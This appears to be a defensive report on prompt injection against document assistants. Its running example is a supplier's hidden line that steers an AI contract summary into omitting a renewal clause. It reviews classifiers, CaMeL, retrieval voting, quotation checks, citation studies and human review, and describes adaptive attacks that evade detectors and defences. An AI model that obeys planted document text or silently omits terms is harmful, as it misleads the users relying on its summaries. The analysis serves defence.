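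Researchers usually measure a defence by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which planted text produces the result the tester wanted. In most of the tests below, that result was an action, a leaked secret or a fixed phrase. A program can detect these, but noticing that a summary omits part of a contract requires knowing what the contract contains.

### Checking files before the model reads them

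The hidden line depends on a difference between the text layer and the visible page, so the most direct check is to compare the two. The software renders each page as an image, runs character recognition on it, and looks for words in the text layer that the recognised text lacks. It can then flag the file or remove those words. Reading the size, colour and position settings stored in the file takes less computation. Zhang and colleagues used this second method on résumés, with some false alarms.

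If the model receives only text that character recognition found on the page, invisible text cannot influence the answer, however the supplier words it. This guarantee covers only what goes into the model. Character recognition may still pick up pale grey type that a person would overlook, and it may misread 180 days in a contract as 130. The software can reduce the risk of misreading by taking the wording from the text layer, using the page image only to confirm which words are visible, and flagging any place where the two disagree. Removing hidden text also deletes legitimate material, such as a picture's text description.

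The check does nothing about visible text. The supplier could print the same request in ordinary type in an annex on page 37, where an employee who wanted a summary to avoid reading 40 pages would probably never look.

A classifier checks both visible and hidden text for suspicious wording. Developers train it on examples of ordinary text and known injections. It then scores each new passage, and the software raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

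Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when few files are bad. Suppose a library holds 100,000 files, fewer than 1,000 of them bad, and the classifier detects 90% of the bad files and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch fewer than 900 bad files.

| Bad files | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Bad files missed |
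|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 |
| 71 | 64 | about 1,000 | 6% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% | 100 |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. The row with 71 bad files uses the rate at which Zhang and colleagues found instructions in résumés, about one in 1,400. With 10 bad files, an employee who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 84 hours to find nine of them. With 1,000 bad files, there would be about 1,890 alarms, and nearly half would be for files that are actually bad.

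If a second classifier had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, running it on the flagged files would reduce the 1,009 alarms in the top row to about 18, of which eight would be true. In practice, both classifiers would probably flag the same unusual but harmless files, such as a security manual that quotes injection attempts.

Ahmed and colleagues combined input screening with a layer that ranks text by source when the software assembles the prompt and another that checks the answer before delivery. On 5,080 samples, the combination cut attack success from 71.4% to 11.3% and added a median delay of 61 milliseconds. It also wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless samples, a rate that would produce 4,800 false alarms in a library of 100,000 harmless files. The team counted an attack as successful if the chatbot abandoned its instructions, leaked confidential text or broke a content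 policy, so a polite summary that left out clause 14 would probably not have counted.

The 90% detection rate in the table assumes that attackers do not adapt their text to the classifier. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who did adapt, using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 participants. Automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four classifiers tested and 71% of the time against the fourth. If adaptation cut the detection rate in the top row to 10%, staff would find one bad file among about 1,000 alarms.

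The same study tested a detector that asks a model to repeat a secret word while reading the suspect text, and treats failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. The testers evaded the detector every time and made the protected model perform a different classification task with over 80% accuracy. This result resembles a slanted summary more than most results do, because the output kept its expected form and only its content was wrong.

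Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks. Classifiers reduce the number of bad files that reach the model, but they guarantee nothing about the answers it writes from the files that get through. The supplier's false note also contains nothing for a classifier to flag, because it reads like any other statement about a contract.

### Marking untrusted text and training models to rank it

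Developers can also make the model less likely to follow text in a document. Spotlighting marks off part of the prompt with special characters or encodes it differently. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the document. These methods require few resources, and David C cites work by Microsoft showing that marking makes injection harder.

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes methods such as StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train a model to follow text in an instruction slot and ignore any instructions in a separate data slot. A related approach, the instruction hierarchy, trains the model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's above the user's and both above anything in a document. Only someone with access to the model's internals can train it this way, so a buyer has to rely on the vendor.

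Ranking instructions resolves conflicts between them, but the supplier's hidden line does not openly conflict with any other instruction. The employee asked for a summary, and the line adds an instruction to omit the renewal term. A model could treat this as extra detail about the same task. Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document works better in this case, provided the model can still report the contract's own requirements.

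Nasr and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded in fixed and adaptive tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and banking.

| Defence | Fixed test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |

The adaptive attackers had plenty of computing power and could see how each defence responded. A supplier who never sees the buyer's summaries lacks that feedback, but may be able to license the same assistant and practise on it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) calls this a transfer setting, in which an attacker develops material against one agent and reuses it on another without testing it there. It also cites an earlier study in which attackers bypassed all eight indirect-injection defences they tested.

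Newer models resist prompt injection better, but attackers still succeed more often when they can make repeated attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which is no longer the company's newest model. In adaptive tests on coding tasks, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures for 10 and 100 attempts would be about 38% and 99%. The lower actual figure for 100 attempts suggests that the model resisted consistently in some scenarios but was vulnerable to repeated attempts in others.

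*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with an automated attacker that changed its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked a secret. The only set-up that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary application code to check each response before delivery. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested with their default safety settings, each leaked every secret. Code can stop a leak because the developer knows the secret in advance and can search for it. A check for clause 14 would need similar knowledge of what the summary should contain.

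These results are consistent with David C's view, written for the NCSC, that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that an outsider can trick into misusing them. He advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain after every control is in place, to be wary of products that claim to stop it, and to consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also recommends that a model processing someone's text have only that person's privileges, a rule that resembles Biba's low-water mark policy. The rule limits actions well, but it does not stop a model from leaving a clause out of a summary, because that requires no special privileges.

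There is still a good case for improving models. A supplier may have only one chance to steer the summary of a contract, so cutting the single-attempt success rate from 50% to 5% would prevent most such attacks. David C expects attackers to need several tries, which gives an organisation that logs failures a chance to notice them. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training models against attacks that adapted during training made them meaningfully more robust, but only to the kinds of attack used. The evidence supports expecting lower success rates, but not a rate of zero.

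Even a rate of zero would not stop the model from omitting clause 14 by mistake or repeating the supplier's false note.

### Separating the plan from the documents

Another family of defences limits what planted text can cause when it does steer the model. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) recalls proposing a two-model design of this kind in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools but never reads the documents, which go to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model writes a summary, the privileged model receives only a placeholder for it, which it can tell the software to display.

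This design does not stop planted text from changing the data that the quarantined model extracts. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document at the address given in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes could make it return an attacker's address. The privileged model would then send the document to the attacker.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, closes the gap as follows:

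1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any documents.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model when it needs something from a document.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, such as a rule that emails may go only to trusted addresses. If an address came from an untrusted document, it can ask the user to approve the message.

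Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the unprotected agent.

For the employee's request, the program might look like this:

```
contract = get_file("Supplier contract")
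summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this contract", contract)
show_user(summary)
```

CaMeL prevents the hidden line from adding a step to this program or sending the contract elsewhere. However, the quarantined model reads the line together with clause 14 and may leave the clause out, which would make the summary wrong without any unauthorised action. The interpreter would tag that summary as coming from the supplier's file, and the policy would let the employee see it because the employee asked for it.

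Tags record where a value came from, so they cannot show whether the value reports its source correctly. A faithful and an unfaithful summary of the same file would have the same tag.

Narisetty and colleagues say that defences like CaMeL do not stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary, and that the CaMeL paper lists such harms as an explicit non-goal. This fits the paper's claim of "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration", which Willison quotes. Later papers describe a similar boundary. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), untrusted content may influence the quarantined model's output but cannot directly determine which privileged actions run. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's policies as constraints on an agent's observable actions.

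A false value can also affect an action that the plan already allows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that fixing the order of steps does not stop malicious content from changing the values passed between them, including values that decide which branch of the program runs. In the buyer's approval workflow, a false answer of "no automatic renewal" from the quarantined model would send the contract to the purchasing manager without legal review, even though the program ran as written. A policy that forbids using any value from a supplier's file to skip legal review would protect the buyer, but the legal department would have to read every supplier's contract.

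CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data by trust or secrecy and carries the labels over to anything derived from it. FIDES also does this, with separate labels for integrity and confidentiality. The labels are reliable only if their starting values are correct. Most systems treat whatever the user types as trusted, so if the employee pastes the contract into the chat box, the supplier's hidden line gets the same trusted label as the employee's own words. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that FIDES's deployed form treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

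Labels are more useful once a system saves an output, because a workflow can then avoid treating an expiry date from the supplier's file as the buyer's own data, although the date may still be wrong.

When Garby reran CaMeL with its policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. In one test with the checks off, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the agent wrote a program that carried out whatever the file requested. An employee who tells an assistant to follow a procedure manual creates a similar risk.

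Four systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, struggled with mostly the same few AgentDojo cases. In one, the user asks the agent to make a payment that a document specifies, so the document legitimately controls the amount and the recipient. In another, the agent quotes hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counts the quoted text as a successful attack. Garby attributes these cases to a general limit of information-flow defences rather than to a weakness in any one design. A contract summary is also beyond that limit, because the supplier's text is supposed to determine what the summary reports.

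Researchers have done few adaptive tests on these systems. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. However, the agent completed only 27.1% of tasks under attack with Progent, compared with 45.2% without it, and the protected runs needed about 15 times as many model calls. The team warns that the 2.6% success rate may partly reflect a weak adaptive attack.

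In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without Progent. In one task, the agent summarising a day's appointments ignored an instruction in a calendar entry to email somebody a security code. The benchmark counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the planted action. If planted text had made the agent leave out an appointment, this might have counted as a failed task but not as a successful attack, so the lack of successful attacks does not show that such summaries are safe.

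### Answering from each passage separately

Some defences do aim to protect the content of an answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which is designed for searches that return a few malicious passages among many useful ones. The software divides the *k* retrieved passages into groups, and the model answers the question from each group separately, so a malicious passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. The software then extracts keywords from the answers, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and drops those whose count is below a threshold. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

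The keyword counts make it possible to calculate how much damage an attacker could do. If an attacker controls *k′* passages and each group contains one passage, the attacker can raise any keyword's count by at most *k′*. The certificate has the form

quality(**r′**, **a**) ≥ τ for every response **r′** the attacker could cause,

where **a** is the correct answer and τ is the guaranteed minimum quality. For questions with a right or wrong answer, τ is 1 if the response is certain to be correct and 0 otherwise. The certificate covers any wording and any position in the search results, so an adaptive attacker cannot break it by writing better text.

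On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack and had a certificate for 38%. For the other 33% that it answered correctly, it guaranteed nothing under attack. Ordinary retrieval answered 69% correctly and had no certificates. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced attack success rates from over 90% to about 10%. *RAGSentinel* (2026), a later method, describes the guarantee as "always" returning accurate responses, but Xiang and colleagues claim it only for certain questions.

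The certificate also depends on assumptions that the buyer may not meet. Calculating it requires the genuine passages and the correct answer. Researchers have both for a test set, but an employee asking a live question has neither. The 38% therefore describes performance on the test set and does not certify any particular answer in the buyer's system. Xiang and colleagues also state that useful genuine passages must outnumber malicious ones. Their main tests used one malicious passage among ten.

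Contract terms often fail that condition because a single clause settles the question. Suppose the search returns clause 14 and three copies of the supplier's false note, and the other passages produce "I don't know". RobustRAG's threshold is

μ = min(α*n*, β),

where *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and α and β are settings. With α at 0.3 and β at 3, chosen here for illustration, *n* is 4 and μ is 1.2. "30 days" appears in three answers and survives. "180 days" appears in one and drops out. The defence would remove the correct notice period before the model wrote its final answer.

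*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) replaces keyword counting with a search for contradictions. The model again answers from each document separately, and a smaller model checks every pair of answers for conflicts. The software keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not conflict. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. The model then reads the full text of the chosen documents, which preserves much more detail than a list of keywords. When GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies from ten documents without an attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80 out of 100, RobustRAG 61 and ordinary retrieval 81. When testers put an injected instruction in the tenth document, ordinary retrieval fell to 10, while ReliabilityRAG scored 79.

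The theorem assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and that the contradiction checker rarely errs. Under these assumptions, the probability of choosing only genuine documents approaches 100% as the number of documents grows. With eight genuine documents, the theorem requires the checker to report false contradictions in fewer than 6.25% of genuine pairs. The method's checker mislabels about 9% of sentence pairs on a standard test, although only some of those errors are false contradictions. For small searches, the method's strong test results are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

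If the search returns clause 14 and one copy of the supplier's note, their answers conflict and the sets are equally large. The method then chooses the higher-ranked document, which would be the note if it resembled the employee's question more closely. The buyer could fix this by ranking documents by record status instead of similarity. But the method would still choose two copies of the note over clause 14 alone, because it considers set size before rank. Shen and colleagues also describe a version that samples documents according to reliability weights, which would help if the buyer gave signed contracts most of the weight.

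Newer methods also rely on agreement among passages. In its default tests, *PRA-RAG* (2026) retrieves eight texts and poisons one of them (20%, rounded down). This setup fits a broad web search better than a library that accepts suppliers' uploads.

These methods also handle omissions poorly. A summary without the renewal term does not contradict one that includes it, so a contradiction checker would miss the omission. Voting on keywords could itself cause the omission, because only one passage in the contract may mention renewal and the threshold would treat it as an outlier.

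Separating the passages is still useful without the vote. If the software splits the contract into clauses and asks the model about each one in a separate call, a hidden line on page 3 cannot affect how the model reads clause 14 on page 22. The software can then collect every answer instead of keeping only the common ones. However, the supplier could still hide the line inside clause 14. A 40-page contract might also need dozens of model calls instead of one.

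### Fixed formats and checked quotations

A fixed format limits what a model may return. In Wen and colleagues' AgentSys, isolated worker agents read outside data, and ordinary code passes their results to the main agent only if they match a schema (a list of permitted fields and types). This isolation alone reduced attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark to 2.19%. With two further checks, the rate fell to 0.78%, and the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than an unprotected one.

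Isolation also keeps planted text from one file out of later steps. Wen and colleagues found that, in agents without a defence, text planted in the first step of a four-step task succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 5.9% for text planted in the third. A document assistant that keeps whole files in a long conversation could have the same problem, so the supplier's hidden line might still affect the answer when the employee later asks the assistant to compare several bids.

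The schema guarantees an answer's form but not its accuracy. A required field for the renewal term would at least show the reader a gap or a value to check, instead of letting the answer omit the term unnoticed. The field should allow "not found", because a model that has to choose between yes and no may guess.

Checked quotation ties each extracted value to the source. The assistant must quote the words that support the value and give their location in the contract. Ordinary code then looks for exactly those words at that location, ignoring differences in spacing and line breaks, and the system rejects the answer if they are not there. This check takes very little computation, and planted text cannot make it accept a quotation that is not in the file.

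However, a matching quotation shows only that the words are in the file. The model may have taken them out of context or ignored a later clause that changes them. For example, it could correctly quote a 30-day period for disputing an invoice from clause 6 but wrongly present it as the notice period for ending the contract. The code should also search only the visible text of an authorised source. Otherwise, it would approve a sentence from the supplier's false note or one hidden in the contract's text layer.

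Checking quotations cannot reveal an omission, because an omitted clause has no quotation to check. For known topics, ordinary code can search the signed contract for words such as "renew", "extend" and "notice", and display every matching clause beside the summary. This search does not use the model, so the hidden line has no effect on it. It will miss a clause stating that the agreement "continues for successive periods" if nobody has listed those words, and it may return many irrelevant clauses.

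### Which measures would save clause 14

The table compares the measures in three situations. In the first two, the supplier wants the summary to leave out the clause. In the third, the employee asks about notice, and the search may return a false note.

| Measure | Hidden request | Same request in visible type | False note giving 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing text that is not visible on the page | Yes, within the limits of character recognition | No | No |
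| Classifier | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Marking text and training the model | Improves the odds | Improves the odds | No |
| CaMeL and information-flow labels | No | No | No, but labels can show where the answer came from |
| Voting across passages | No, and may discard the clause | No, and may discard the clause | Only if genuine passages outnumber false ones |
| Required field for renewal | Replaces a silent omission with a value or gap to check | Same | No |
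| Checked quotation | Only if the system requires a quotation on renewal | Same | Only if it accepts quotations solely from the signed contract |
| Keyword search of the signed contract | Yes, if the clause contains a listed word | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |

Combining several of these measures would protect the buyer most. The software could select the signed contract by its record status, remove text not visible on the page, and ask the model about each clause separately. For renewal, price, termination and liability, it would require a quotation and check it against the contract. It would also display the keyword search results, so clause 14 could still appear if the model's answer omitted it. CaMeL or similar controls would remain useful for any actions that follow.

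This design requires more model calls and gives the employee a longer document to read. It also protects only the topics on the list. The employee would still depend on the model's free-text summary to learn of an unusual term, such as a ban on buying from the supplier's competitors.

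## Whether citations and human review catch a steered answer

A common reply to the risk that remains after these defences is that readers can check the answer for themselves. This argument from checkability has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The assistant cites its sources.
2. Readers can open those sources.
3. Readers will open them when it matters.
4. Opening them reveals the error.
5. Steering is therefore tolerable, because somebody will catch it before it does harm.

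The first two premises often hold for an answer on a screen. Aino, for example, lists its source documents. But an employee given a link to a 40-page contract still has to find the right passage, and someone in purchasing may not have permission to open the signed contract. Once somebody pastes a notice period into an email, or the system saves it in a column, the next reader may see it without the link.

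### Four tests of a citation

Suppose the assistant tells an employee that the notice period is 30 days and cites the supplier's false note.

| Question | How to find out | The supplier's note |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Open it | Yes |
| Does it support the claim? | Read the cited passage | Yes, it gives 30 days |
| Did the model rely on it? | Remove it and ask again | Yes, the answer changes to 180 days |
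| Is it authoritative for this question? | Look up its record status and who uploaded it | No |

An employee who opens the note will read "30 days" and probably trust the false answer more. They can discover the problem only by asking the last question, so the assistant should show each source's status and uploader beside the link.

Checking a quotation against the file shows whether the passage occurs there, but it can't fully establish whether the passage is useful for the question. *ResearchQA* (2026), a test of question answering on scientific papers, therefore scores the two separately.

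A model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). They found that up to 57% of citations did not reflect real reliance on the source. Post-rationalisation is less likely with a private contract, which the model has probably never seen in training.

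Asking the model which source it used is an unreliable test. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions. *ProvenAI* (2026) also removes sources to measure their influence. But if the supplier had uploaded three copies of the note, removing one might not change the answer, so an investigator would have to remove everything from that supplier at once.

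A bad citation can occasionally help the reader catch an error. *FACTUM* (2026) gives an example in which a model states a correct fact but cites a source that conflicts with it. If the assistant took "30 days" from the supplier's note but cited clause 14, an employee who opened the clause would see 180 days there.

### How often citations support the claim

Citations are much more reliable when an assistant searches for sources, but some are still wrong. *MagTrace* (2026), which describes a system that extracts findings on magnetic materials from scientific papers, compared answers from memory with answers backed by a literature search. The cited abstracts contradicted the claim 17% of the time in answers from memory and 5% to 7% of the time in answers backed by a search. The check covered only abstracts, so the full papers might have supported some of the claims.

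*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations by AI agents answering biomedical research questions. All the cited sources existed, but only 37.4% fully supported the claim. Another 46.7% supported it partly, and 15.9% did not support it. A second AI judge found that 10.6% did not support it. Partial support can be a serious problem when the cited source is a contract. For example, clause 14 would only partly support a statement that the buyer may leave at any time with 180 days' notice, because the notice has to arrive 180 days before expiry.

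The test closest to the buyer's situation is *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs averaging 40.6 pages. Each model had to answer and mark the region of the page that supports the answer.

| Model | Answer score | Score when the cited region must also be right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

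The three models gave answers of similar quality, so a buyer could not infer good citations from good answers. The gap between the two columns is only a rough measure of bad citation, because the first column gives partial credit. Some models may also have found the right passage but marked its position inaccurately. Citing the page instead would avoid that problem, but the employee would have to read more.

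CiteVQA also measured how much of the essential evidence each model cited. It masked passages one at a time and counted a passage as essential if a strong model could no longer answer without it. Gemini cited 66.0% of the essential passages and GPT-5.4 cited 31.0%, so a reader who opened every link would still miss much of the evidence the answer depended on.

Software can check citations after the model has written its answer. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that reads both the text and the picture of the cited page. It caught 97.3% to 98.6% of citation errors, depending on the model behind it, and wrongly rejected 5% to 12% of good citations. A version that read only the extracted text wrongly rejected 44% to 49%. The documents were mostly scans, so the gap would probably be smaller for contracts saved directly from a word processor. Using the picture would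 also help the buyer detect claims taken from hidden text, because such claims would have no visible support on the page.

The same study shows why citation-error figures need human checking. Automatic labelling found 2,468 apparent errors. Two people then examined the disputed cases, judged 450 of them to be good citations, and disagreed about another 109.

None of these tests involved planted documents, so the figures cover only errors made without deliberate steering. Even perfect citation scores would not expose the supplier's note. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing AI research tools, defines citation accuracy as the share of citations that support their statements, and thoroughness as the share of all supporting sources that the answer cites. The answer "30 days", cited to the note, would score 100% on both if no other file gave that figure. Omitting clause 14 would not lower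 either score, because the clause does not support the statement.

### Whether readers open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed browsing data from 900 US adults for March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits. The buyer's employee would probably check a citation more often than this, because a contract matters more than most web searches.

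In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems, on questions such as why leaves change colour. For every system, the rates at which students clicked on a reference or hovered over it were below 25%. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 12% for clicking and 22% for hovering. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The study was small, and pointer movements are an imperfect measure of attention, but the students opened few sources even though they were explicitly told to evaluate accuracy.

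Citations can also raise trust without anyone reading them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed participants a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Participants chose whether to check, so distrust may have led them to do so.

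All of this evidence concerns ordinary answers. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) comes closer to deliberate steering, because the researchers framed some summaries around benefits and others around harms. The summaries influenced what people thought. One participant reported seeing no AI summary, but later told the researchers that this was wrong and that they had missed it because they were concentrating on other parts of the page.

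These experiments do not show how a deadline or a confident tone would affect checking, because the student study compared chat systems and the trust experiment varied citations. A busy employee would presumably open fewer sources, and readers would probably check a definite "30 days" less than "one file suggests 30 days". But the size of either effect in a document system is unknown.

The third premise is only that readers will check when it matters. However, the employee may be using the summary to decide whether the contract matters. If the supplier's hidden line leads the model to describe the contract as "standard and low-risk", it removes the employee's reason to open the contract. The decision to check should therefore depend on something the supplier's text cannot change, such as the contract's value in the buyer's purchasing records.

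### What readers find when they check

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how well experts find omissions. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews of AI-written medical summaries. With the source available, their task was to highlight important content the summary had left out and then edit the summary. In the 38 reviews without software assistance, they found 50.4% of the omissions on average. One clinician found 70%, another 63%, and the third 20%.

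The conditions favoured the clinicians, who were co-authors of the study and knew they were looking for omissions. The source documents were also short, averaging 52 sentences in one collection and 115 in the other. However, a model decided which omissions counted as important, so some apparent misses may have been disagreements with its judgement. When they worked without assistance, the clinicians also removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences. This is a poor measure of how many errors they noticed, because one clinician rewrote most of the summaries from scratch.

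The summaries contained language model errors that nobody had planted. An experienced contract manager might do better with clause 14, because most contracts mention renewal and its absence would look odd. But a supplier could choose a less familiar term that nobody would expect to see, such as the ban on buying from competitors.

Omission is the hardest kind of steering to catch because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) puts it, "an omitted fact leaves no output span to verify". When the summary omits clause 14, no citation links to that clause, so the employee can catch the omission only by reading the contract that the summary was meant to replace.

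Models also omit material without any steering. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of medical charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five unsupported statements. A reader who noticed a missing renewal term could therefore reasonably assume the model had made an ordinary mistake, and might never look for a hidden line.

Automated checkers have the same difficulty. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and tested whether a model scored the flawed note lower, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. The eight designs they compared succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission.

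The checkers improved when Fox and colleagues replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with a two-step procedure. The model first listed the facts in the source, then looked for each one in the note. The better of two versions flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones, which is useful but still misses most of the flawed notes.

Other methods also start from the source. COVERAGE-TRACE replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures how much the model's probability for the existing summary drops. If changing "three years" to "one year" in clause 14 makes almost no difference, the summary probably does not mention the renewal term. Someone has to choose the fact first. OmitEHR learns which facts to look for from summaries that clinicians wrote. A buyer with a large archive of contract summaries could try the same approach.

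The clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study did better with software flags. Together, they and the software covered 79.0% of omissions, and reviews took no longer than before. But for the three collections with the longest documents, the software had to flag 62% to 72% of all source sentences to keep missed omissions below a target of 15%, so a reviewer would still have to read most of the document. The statistical guarantee also depends on the assumption that new documents resemble those used to set the thresholds, and a supplier who writes a contract to defeat the checker breaks that assumption.

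A model that checks the summary against the contract also receives the supplier's hidden line, which might steer it too. Neither Fox and colleagues nor Bedi and colleagues tested whether it does. The checker needs the same protection against hidden text as the model that wrote the summary.

### The best case for review, and its cost

Review works better if the organisation plans it instead of leaving it to whoever reads the summary. For high-value contracts, the buyer could have a contract specialist read the document and list the important terms before seeing the summary. A colleague would then compare the list with the summary. Because the specialist would not yet have seen the summary, the supplier's hidden line could not influence the list.

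A second independent reader could catch some omissions the first one missed. If each reader had a 50.4% chance of finding a given omission and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would find about 75% of omissions. The real figure would probably be lower, because both would tend to overlook the same obscure clauses.

The reviewer should also see each page beside the text the software extracted from it. A hidden line would then stand out because nothing on the page matches it.

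The main objection to this kind of review is the time it takes. The unaided clinicians took 11.4 minutes per review, or 8.4 seconds per source sentence. At that pace, carefully reviewing the summary of a 40-page contract with 16 sentences per page would take about 90 minutes. A buyer with 1,000 contracts would need about 1,500 hours to review every summary. Reviewing only the summaries of the 50 most valuable contracts would take 75 hours, or 150 with a second reader.

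The buyer could also review a random sample of 20 from the other 950 contracts, which would take another 30 hours. If suppliers had steered 10% of those summaries, a reviewer who found half of the omissions would have about a 64% chance of catching at least one. If only one supplier had steered a summary, the chance would be about 1%. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to detect widespread steering but gives almost no protection against a single dishonest supplier.

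Experience with AI-drafted replies to patients suggests that organisations can underestimate how much work review takes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers in New York City, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system also wrote drafts for messages that nobody answered, which added to the reading. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In real-world pilots, clinicians nearly always had to edit them, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that their workload had fallen. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations in which drafts could add editing work.

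Replying to a patient differs from summarising a contract, and a clinician who edits a draft can at least see the patient's message. But the buyer faces the same trade-off, because each minute of checking reduces the time the summary saves. For contracts that nobody reviews, the buyer must either accept that some omissions will go unnoticed or require staff to read the relevant clauses before they sign, renew or cancel.

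## What vulnerability programmes, standards and laws cover

If an employee of the buyer finds the supplier's hidden line and reports it to the company that sells the assistant, the company's response depends on whether it counts a steered answer as a security vulnerability. Security teams usually rate a vulnerability's severity, fix it and publish a notice for customers. A complaint about a bad answer normally goes to the people who train or tune the model, and other customers may never hear of it. Many vendors also run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting vulnerabilities, and the rules of these programmes show what the vendors count as a vulnerability.

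### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft publishes a table of severity ratings for flaws in AI systems. The 2024 version includes these:

| What the attacker can do | Rating |
|---|---|
| Use injection to take another user's data or perform privileged actions, without the user doing anything | Critical |
| The same, if the user has to do something first, such as click | Important |
| Use injection to influence the generated output | Content-related issue |
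| Poison a model that produces content for other users or informs decisions about them | Critical |
| Poison a model whose output affects only the attacker | Low |

The supplier's hidden line belongs in the third row, which has no severity rating. Microsoft assesses content-related issues separately, under its responsible AI principles.

Microsoft used different criteria when it introduced the ratings in 2023. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* said that a manipulated response would be rated more severe if other users see it or if it informs decisions about them. The contract summary seems to qualify, because the supplier wrote the hidden line and the employee reads the result. But the post also required an injection to change the model's behaviour substantially, and gave the example of a command that makes the model perform a completely different task. A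 model that omits clause 14 is still summarising the contract, so Microsoft might have rejected the report even then.

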